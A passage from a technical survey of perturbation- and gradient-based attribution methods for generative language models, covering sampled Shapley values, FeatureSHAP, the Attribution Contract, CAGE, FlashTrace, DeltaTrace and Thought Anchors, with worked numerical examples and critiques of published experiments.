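Permutation sampling preserves efficiency without a full cache, as long as the program uses the same answer to end one step and begin the next within each order. The next order can draw new answers for the same coalitions. The scores then sum to the average value of the full prompt minus the average value of the empty one.

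### What the axioms guarantee for sampled answers

Naudot and colleagues compared four variants. One is leave-one-out, which they call the counterfactual method. Another, the sliding window, computes Shapley values within a window of neighbouring parts and keeps the rest of the prompt in place. The window moves along one part at a time, and each part's score is its average over the windows that contain it. This method is the same as leave-one-out when the window is one part long, and gives ordinary Shapley values when the window covers the whole prompt.

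| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley with new draws | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley with caching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries mean that a property holds for the stored values, but it may not hold for the model that produced them. Naudot and colleagues explain that the null player property applies if adding a part is never observed to change the value, which will almost never happen with random answers. Suppose the word "please" has no influence on the probabilities of a model's answers. The prompts with and without "please" are still different coalitions, each with its own randomly drawn answer, so their values will usually differ and "please" will get a nonzero score. Caching doesn't help, because it only prevents a second draw for the same coalition.

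The sliding-window row rests on a small example with four parts, a to d, and windows of two. The value is 1 for {a, b} and for {b, c}, 2 for all four parts, and 0 for every other coalition. Naudot and colleagues give scores of ½, ½, ¼ and 0, but these follow only if one removes the parts outside the window. Their algorithm keeps those parts in. In the window {c, d}, for instance, a and b are always present, so the values run from 1 for {a, b} to 0 with either c or d added and 2 with both. Each of c and d then gets ½(0 − 1) + ½(2 − 0) = 0.5. The algorithm as stated gives:

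| Part | Window {a, b} | Window {b, c} | Window {c, d} | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | | | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | | 1 |
| c | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| d | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The conclusion still holds after the correction. The scores sum to 3.25, not to the change of 2, and a and c get different scores even though they are interchangeable in the game.

However, the window keeps the number of coalitions manageable. Ten parts and a window of three require at most 8 × 8 = 64 coalitions, compared with 1,024 without the window. The approach resembles L-SHAP in MExGen, which also keeps distant parts in place.

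Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on lists of symptoms, using GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2, which allows only a little randomness. Each symptom was a player, and the prompt asked which disease the patient most likely had. The value function was the cosine similarity between embeddings of the new answer and the original one. They used Shapley values computed with new draws as the standard and measured how closely the other methods matched them.

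The cached version's agreement with the standard was the steadiest as the number of symptoms varied. Leave-one-out's agreement fluctuated, and that of a three-symptom window fell in between. As the number of symptoms rose from four to ten, running time grew exponentially for both full Shapley versions and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the window.

These results measure how closely the methods agree with a standard that is itself noisy. The standard is the one version of the full Shapley calculation that fails efficiency, and a second run would give different scores. It would be more useful to average many answers per coalition, or to repeat each method several times to see how much its scores vary. The experiment also doesn't test whether the scores predict what the model does when a symptom is missing.

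### Explaining the average answer

An obvious reply to the problem of random draws is to explain the expected score instead. Let

v̄(S) = E[s(R, y)],

where R is a random answer to the prompt with the parts in S, y is the reference output, and s is their similarity. This expectation is a fixed number for each coalition, so its exact Shapley values have all four guarantees. A part that doesn't affect the probabilities of the answers now scores exactly zero.

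In practice, the program has to estimate the expectation from a sample of answers. Naudot and colleagues write that repeated sampling makes the scores more stable but doesn't restore efficiency. This is true if the program draws a new batch of answers each time it needs a coalition's value, though the error shrinks as the batches grow. In the "Refuse politely" example, if the value for "Refuse" alone has a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical error in the sum of the scores is 0.14 with single draws and 0.03 with batches of 25. If the program instead stores one average per coalition and reuses it, the estimated scores satisfy efficiency exactly, whatever the batch size.

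Generating several answers per coalition requires more model calls. For ten parts, 25 answers per coalition means 25,600 answers. Using only a sample of the coalitions reduces this number but adds another source of error. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues checked Kernel SHAP scores from 1,500 coalitions on 32 examples with 802 parts in total. Kernel SHAP satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player property in expectation, but they found gaps when they tested each property. They attribute the gaps to measurement noise, some of it from the tests themselves.

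More sampling doesn't remove the dependence on the reference output y, which is also a random draw. Suppose a user asks for a pet suited to a small flat. With the full prompt, the model outputs "cat" or "fish" with equal probability. Without the word "small", it outputs "cat" or "dog" with equal probability. Let the score s be 1 if an answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "cat", removing "small" leaves the expected score at ½, so the word seems irrelevant. If the reference is "fish", the expected score falls from ½ to 0. Sampling more answers to the shortened prompts won't reconcile these explanations, because each explains a different reference output.

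If a program uses the reference output as the only answer to the full prompt, it sets v(N) to 1 because it compares the reference with itself. With "cat" as the reference, removing "small" then seems to lower the value from 1 to ½, although "cat" is exactly as likely as before. The whole drop comes from ordinary variation in the model's answers. Sampling new answers to the full prompt avoids this error.

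One can also average over the reference output, so that a coalition's value is the expected similarity between a random answer to the shortened prompt and a random answer to the full one. In the pet example, this is ½ with the full prompt and ¼ without "small", whichever answer the user saw. The guarantees hold for this average too, but the scores no longer explain why the model gave the answer the user saw.

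### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, abandon the single reference output and compare two sets of sampled answers. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, is not a Shapley method. It works on one token at a time:

1. It samples several answers to the original prompt.
2. It replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours, meaning a token with a similar embedding, and samples answers to the changed prompt.
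3. It compares the two sets, and repeats the procedure with other neighbours.
4. It averages the results into an effect size and a p-value for the token.

The comparison uses the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within each set. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the pet example, if different animals are a distance of 1 apart, two answers differ with probability ¾ when they come from different sets and ½ when they come from the same set, so the energy distance is 2 × ¾ − ½ − ½ = ½. A model that answers at random but ignores the change would score about zero. TokenSHAP and llmSHAP don't guarantee a score near zero for such a model.

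Replacing a token with a close neighbour also keeps the prompt more natural than deleting it, but it measures only the effect of the difference between the two tokens. Swapping "small" for "tiny" may change nothing, even if the model relies heavily on the size of the flat. Because the method never changes two tokens together, it can also miss information that the prompt states twice, as leave-one-out does.

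The p-values require caution because a test with few samples can easily miss a real effect. In an example about a clinical prompt, none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect, and Rauba and colleagues take this to confirm that the model is stable. Averaging the p-values makes a missed effect more likely. If one replacement clearly changes the answers (p = 0.01) and another doesn't (p = 0.6), the average is about 0.3 and the token appears to have no effect.

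Rauba and colleagues compared token rankings across seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44. They interpret this as evidence that the method detects differences between models, but noisy scores would also produce low correlations. Repeating the analysis on the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise. They did find that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stabilized as they sampled more answers.

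### FeatureSHAP: explaining generated code

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on TokenSHAP to explain models that write or summarize code. Its method, FeatureSHAP, uses larger players, called features. For writing code, GPT-4.1 mini divides the request into pieces such as the main instruction, a constraint or a description of the output. For summarizing code, a parser divides the program into its top-level statements.

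The scalarizer for summaries is BERTScore. For code, it is CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two programs. Vitale and colleagues rejected a pass-or-fail test of the code because the original and altered programs may both fail, which would make every part of the request look unimportant.

The experiments used greedy decoding (temperature 0) to avoid random answers. But the division of a request into features, which are the players in the Shapley calculation, can still vary randomly. When GPT-4.1 mini divided each request ten times, its most common division appeared in 86% of runs on average. It gave the same division every time for at least half the requests, but for some the most common division appeared only twice.

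The experiments set TokenSHAP's sampling ratio to 0, so FeatureSHAP tested only prompts that lacked one feature and ranked the features as leave-one-out would. It was fast because it needed only about seven perturbations to explain a piece of generated code, whereas seven features have 128 coalitions. TokenSHAP needed about 142 perturbations because it removes one token at a time. With GPT-4.1 nano, FeatureSHAP took 15 seconds and cost about $0.002 per explanation of generated code, while TokenSHAP took 51 seconds and cost $0.015.

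Vitale and colleagues improved on the injected-word test by keeping only cases in which the inserted text left the model's output identical. They inserted either a nonsensical sentence or a feature from another example in the dataset. The table shows the inserted feature's average score in the second, more realistic setting. A lower score is better, and the scores for each prompt sum to 1. The "prompted model" is GPT-5 mini, which read the prompt, the output and the list of features and assigned scores.

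| Task and explained model | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Prompted model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Writing code, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Summarizing, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.163 |
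| Summarizing, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.180 |
| Summarizing, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
| Summarizing, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP's median score was 0 in every row, but the test almost guarantees this result. Removing the inserted feature restores the original prompt, which the filter has confirmed gives the same output. FeatureSHAP tests that prompt, so the inserted feature gets a similarity of 1 and no other feature can rank below it. TokenSHAP never tests that prompt. It removes single tokens from the inserted text, and the filter doesn't ensure that the output then stays the same. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether larger players make explanations more faithful.

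The prompted model did about as well as FeatureSHAP without running the explained model. Vitale and colleagues note that it could recognize the inserted text because that text didn't fit the rest of the prompt. A method can evidently pass this test by predicting which text ought to matter. A harder test would be to insert text that looks irrelevant but does change the output, and check that it gets a high score.

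Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 people, nearly half of them doctoral students. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. As in the MExGen study, participants didn't see what the model wrote without the highlighted parts. Some expected the scores to help them revise a prompt when the model had neglected a requirement. Another participant worried that the highlights could lead people to approve code that handled the highlighted requirements well but ignored the others.

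## The Attribution Contract and CAGE: when a model's own words become its input

Each token that a generator writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an explanation of a later token can credit the prompt, the words the model has already written, or both. This is a further obstacle that no scalarizer removes.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* illustrates this with a translation. A model is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". What explains "noir" depends on the rules:

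- If the generated prefix can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because these words help predict the next one.
- If the prefix stays fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".
- If the whole sentence is the target, credit again goes only to the prompt, but for all four French words. "Dog" can now earn credit for "chien".

Shapley values depend on the rules in the same way. In the invented numbers below, the rest of the prompt always stays in place.

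| Present | Log-probability of "noir" (base 2) |
|---|---|
| neither "black" nor the prefix | −12 |
| "black" | −6 |
| prefix | −5 |
| both | −1 |

With two players, "black" scores ½(6 + 4) = 5 and the prefix scores ½(7 + 5) = 6, which together account for the full change of 11. If the prefix stays fixed, "black" is the only player and scores −1 − (−5) = 4. Efficiency holds in both cases, but the second score covers only what "black" adds when "Le chien est" is already given. By linearity, the score of "black" for the whole sentence is this 4 plus its contributions to "Le", "chien" and "est", which is the sequence log-probability score that Captum uses.

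### Five choices behind a score

The paper uses the term Attribution Contract for a statement of five choices, without which an attribution score has no definite meaning:

- **Score:** the number to explain, such as the probability of "noir" or its logarithm.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed. A fixed prefix remains in the model's input at its real value, but the method never perturbs it.
- **Output:** the target, which may be one token, a passage or the whole response.
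- **Process:** how the model generates. Most models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model refines a whole text over several rounds, so one could also ask which round settled on a word.
- **Eligible features:** the parts that can receive credit.

In a Shapley calculation, the eligible features are the players. The score and the output define the value function, and the conditioning determines what remains when the coalition is empty.

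The paper warns mainly against what it calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model summarizes a document and adds a fact that the document doesn't contain, and someone runs an attribution method on the invented token, with the document and the summary so far as input. Most of the credit goes to the summary's preceding words. It would be a mistake to conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error, because the scores only show which words helped predict the next token. To find out which part of the document led to the invented fact, one has to hold the summary up to that point fixed and assign credit only to the document.

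This correction has its own flaw, because fixing the prefix gives the document no credit for influencing it. If the summary already reads "The company was founded in", some year will almost certainly follow, but the document may have prompted the model to mention the founding at all. A low score for the document could then mislead in much the same way.

### Measurements with a gradient method

All the paper's experiments applied Integrated Gradients, which sums slopes along a path without deleting any words, to OLMoE-1B-7B. They used 120 questions from Natural Questions, with answers of up to 16 tokens. When every earlier token could receive credit, the generated prefix got 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and tokens that mark the chat's layout the remaining 36%.

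Fixing the prefix also changed how the prompt's tokens ranked by attribution. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63 and shared on average only 56% of their top five tokens. Switching between the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output token gave the correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 mentioned earlier.

These choices also matter for perturbation methods, as the "noir" example shows for the choice of players, but the figures don't carry over. Leave-one-out keeps the prefix in place when it removes a prompt word, so making the prefix ineligible doesn't change the order of the prompt's words, and the correlation would be exactly 1. Leave-one-out also ranks words identically by probability and log-probability, because a larger drop in one is always a larger drop in the other. With Shapley values, the order can change in both cases because they average over coalitions. Using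 the logit can give a different order with either method, because the probability also depends on the logits of all other tokens.

The results on expert routing don't carry over at all. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Integrated Gradients should satisfy completeness, its counterpart to Shapley efficiency, which means its scores should sum to the change in the model's output. But the router can switch experts along the path, causing a jump in the output that the gradients don't reflect. The median gap between the summed scores and the actual change was 121% of that change with 50 steps along the path and 47% with 200. Keeping the original choice of experts reduced the gap to 37% and 17%, respectively.

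A perturbation method subtracts one actual output from another, so it counts such jumps in full. Shapley estimates from sampled orders therefore still satisfy efficiency, whatever the router does. This also means the impossibility theorem can still apply to them, because they meet its completeness condition, which Integrated Gradients fails on this model.

Despite the gaps, the Integrated Gradients rankings beat random ones on 91% of the target tokens in a deletion test, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to the result. Random rankings are easy to beat, but this fits the earlier finding that scores can add up correctly without being faithful, and shows that they can also be faithful without adding up correctly.

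### CAGE: passing credit back to the prompt

Fixing the prefix causes the most trouble when a model reasons before it answers. For example, given the prompt "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 5 pens. How many are left?", the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". Hiding the first sentence of the prompt may barely affect the second step, because the 12 calculated from that sentence is still in the prefix. The sentence has a small direct effect on the answer when the words in between are fixed, but a large indirect effect through the first step.

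*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with Qwen3-8B, using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. When only prompt tokens were ranked, the share of the relevant ones that appeared in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. Ignoring the generated tokens after the calculation therefore doesn't recover the missing influence.

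CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which Walker and Ewetz (2025) introduced in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follows the credit back through the generated text:

1. It applies an existing attribution method to each generated token or sentence, giving scores to everything before it.
2. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum. The results are the weights of a graph, and the weights leading into each generated part sum to 1.
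3. It multiplies the weights along every path from the prompt to the target and adds up the products.

If A is the matrix of weights, with a row for each part that gives credit and a column for each part that receives it, the total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct influence, A² the influence through one intermediate part, and so on. The sum ends because credit only moves towards earlier text.

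The simplest graph of the pen problem has three nodes: the prompt, the first step and the answer. Suppose all the credit for the first step goes to the prompt, while the credit for the answer is split, with 0.3 going to the prompt and 0.7 to the first step. With the nodes in that order, the rows of A are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.7, 0). The only nonzero entry of A² is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which is the prompt's indirect credit for the answer, through the first step. The prompt's total credit for the answer is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.

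With a single prompt node the total is always 1. The method becomes informative when the prompt has several parts:

| Credit for the answer | "3 boxes of 4 pens" | "gives away 5 pens" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Through the first step | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Total | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Direct scores alone make the second sentence look five times as important as the first. CAGE puts the first sentence ahead.

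The totals are shares of credit that sum to 1 even if the prompt hardly changed the answer's probability, so they don't measure the size of the prompt's effect, and CAGE does not satisfy efficiency. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any part of the prompt that made the answer less likely. Shapley values could supply the initial scores, though Walker and Ewetz did not use them. A prompt part that affects no generated token would then still get zero, and two interchangeable parts would still get equal scores, but step 2 would break linearity.

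More fundamentally, CAGE assumes that influence passes through a step in fixed proportions. Suppose the first step read "3 × 4 = 12, and Ann is generous", with the remark about Ann coming from the second sentence of the prompt. The answer depends only on the 12, but CAGE would pass part of its credit through the remark to the second sentence. Using tokens instead of sentences reduces this problem but takes more computation.

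### Results on reasoning tasks

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up direct scores, using the same initial scores for both. They measured coverage on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. Coverage is the fraction of necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The table shows results for two of the five methods used to compute the initial scores.

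| Model | Leave-one-out, direct | Leave-one-out, CAGE | Integrated Gradients, direct | Integrated Gradients, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.237 | 0.420 | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.191 | 0.442 | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.582 | 0.580 |

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average improvement across all 20 was 40%. Coverage scores are higher when credit is spread evenly, which tends to happen when credit is passed along many paths. Even in its best result, CAGE missed more than a third of the necessary sentences.

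The deletion tests are more consistent. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, which covered arithmetic, questions that combine several facts, and copying facts from a list. The average improvement ranged from 11% to 16% across the sets of tests, although some differences were as small as 0.185 against 0.184. Keeping negative scores and leaving out the division made the results worse, because values grew or cancelled as they passed through the graph.

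In one example, a model listed facts from its prompt, and CAGE gave credit for the later facts to a prompt sentence that the model had already copied. This does not necessarily show that the model kept track of used facts to avoid repeating them, as Walker and Ewetz suggest, because CAGE would assign such credit whenever the initial method gave any weight to the copied sentence, for whatever reason.

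### Longer reasoning and conversations

Scoring every generated token against all earlier text is slow when the reasoning is thousands of tokens long. Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace treats a whole passage as one target. It first explains the answer, then explains the reasoning tokens together, weighted by the credit they received in the first round. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a passage of 5,000 tokens, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes. On tasks that required following chains of variable assignments, it found 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens, while competing methods found at most about 25%.

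FlashTrace normally takes only one step back through the reasoning. On questions that combine several facts, a slower version that traced every token separately did slightly better in a deletion test. Its area under the curve was 0.116, compared with 0.128 for the normal version (lower is better).

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a limited search can miss. A vision-language model used an officer's cap as evidence in its reasoning about a picture. Among the image's 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct influence, 51st along the strongest path, and 2nd when the paper's method, VTRACE, added up influence along all paths. VTRACE uses nearly the same matrix formula as CAGE. It also measures how much the response's log-probability falls without the image, without the text and without both, then uses a two-player Shapley calculation to set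 the total credit for each.

*DeltaTrace* makes the reasoning part of the target, so it doesn't have to trace paths between generated tokens. In the pen problem, "3 boxes of 4 pens" would get credit for making "3 × 4 = 12" likely, as well as for its direct effect on the answer. The method runs the model on the same fixed response twice, once with the full prompt and once with the prompt tokens to be explained replaced by an end-of-text token. It then works backwards through the network and divides the change at each operation among that operation's inputs.

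When two multiplied numbers both change, DeltaTrace splits the effect of their interaction equally. If 2 × 3 becomes 4 × 5, the product rises by 14, and DeltaTrace attributes 8 to the first number and 6 to the second. These are the Shapley values of a two-player game. The prompt tokens' scores sum exactly to the change in the response's log-probability, but they are not Shapley values, because the method never runs the model with only some of those tokens replaced.

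DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace in the main deletion test on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. On difficult mathematics problems, the area was 0.232 for DeltaTrace and 0.349 for FlashTrace. This test tracks the probability of the reasoning and answer together, which is what DeltaTrace explains, while FlashTrace starts from the answer. A dead end in the reasoning counts fully towards the DeltaTrace score even if the answer didn't depend on it, so the result doesn't show which method better explains the answer.

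Perturbation methods can also score the links between reasoning steps. AttriCoT, described in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removes one prompt sentence or reasoning step at a time and records the log-probability of every later step. A regression turns the changes in log-probability into a score for each pair of removed text and later step. Five prompt sentences and 40 steps need only 45 perturbed runs, because each run contributes to the scores for all later steps.

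In tests on four models and five datasets, AttriCoT was almost always more faithful than a similar method based on changes in the whole token distribution. The tests tracked log-probability, as AttriCoT does, which probably helped it. The scores also suggest that early steps depended heavily on the prompt, the steps after them depended on it less, and reliance rose again in the middle or later part of the reasoning. The paper suggests that models return to the question to check an answer, but does not test this explanation.

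HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, explains one target token at a time. On GPT-J, an older model, it scored 10.3 on one measure of faithfulness, while no rival exceeded 2.1. Pramanik and colleagues also built a dataset that joins an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer, and HETA gave more credit to the right passage than its rivals did. But this test covers only the first token of the answer, before there is any generated text that could receive credit instead. The test's published scores are also hard to interpret. Each score is one share of the credit minus another, so it cannot exceed 1 as defined, yet HETA's score for GPT-J is 4.80. HETA's higher running time and memory use and its lower efficiency on long texts limit its use for long reasoning.

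The same problem arises between the turns of a conversation. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's AI agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. Ordinary attribution points to the preceding message, which only confirms the cancellation. The Tokengeist method repeats the attribution for each earlier turn it finds, and so reaches the customer's health reason and the original booking details. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

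Language models produced the reference answers for that benchmark, with some human checks. These answers mark where information came from, but don't show that removing a source would have changed the agent's reply. Many of the conversations also came from GPT-4.1, while a different model supplied the attribution scores. The results are therefore better evidence that Tokengeist can find the origin of a claim than that it explains the original model's behaviour.

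### Rerunning the generation

MExGen and TokenSHAP capture indirect effects without a graph, because they generate a new text for each coalition. In the pen problem, suppose hiding "3 boxes of 4 pens" while keeping the written reasoning fixed lowers the probability of the answer 7 from 0.98 to 0.95. This drop is the direct effect. If the model starts again without that phrase, it can't work out that there are 12 pens, and the probability might fall from 0.98 to 0.02, which would be the total effect.

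For a question with a short final answer, the total effect has a natural value function:

v(S) = Σ p(r | x_S) × p(answer | x_S, r), summed over all possible reasoning texts r.

This is the probability of the answer after any reasoning the model might write. Like the expected similarity score for sampled answers, it keeps all four guarantees but takes many runs per coalition to estimate.

However, these scores no longer explain the reasoning the user saw. Without the first sentence, the model might ask how many pens Ann had and never write "3 × 4 = 12". We can't explain what made that step likely using a run that doesn't contain it, and the step can't be a player because the set of players has to stay the same. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* therefore requires tests of a fixed-text explanation to score the original text again and treats regeneration as a separate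 contract.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on the reasoning steps in 20 mathematics solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They measured a sentence's total effect by letting the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then comparing the final answers. They left out continuations in which the model wrote a similar sentence again. They measured direct effects by keeping the text fixed, blocking all attention to one sentence and recording how the predictions for later sentences changed.

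The two measures of one sentence's influence on another had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, and blocking attention may disturb the model in unusual ways. But indirect effects that build up over distance would explain why the correlation is higher at short range.

The choice of measure also changed which kinds of sentence seemed important. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model and made it answer at once, calculations shifted the answer most. When they let it continue freely, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more effect. A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still have little effect in a rerun, because an earlier plan leads the model to carry it out anyway. These measurements require a lot of computation, since the solutions averaged 144 sentences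 and 100 continuations from each sentence come to about 14,400 per solution.
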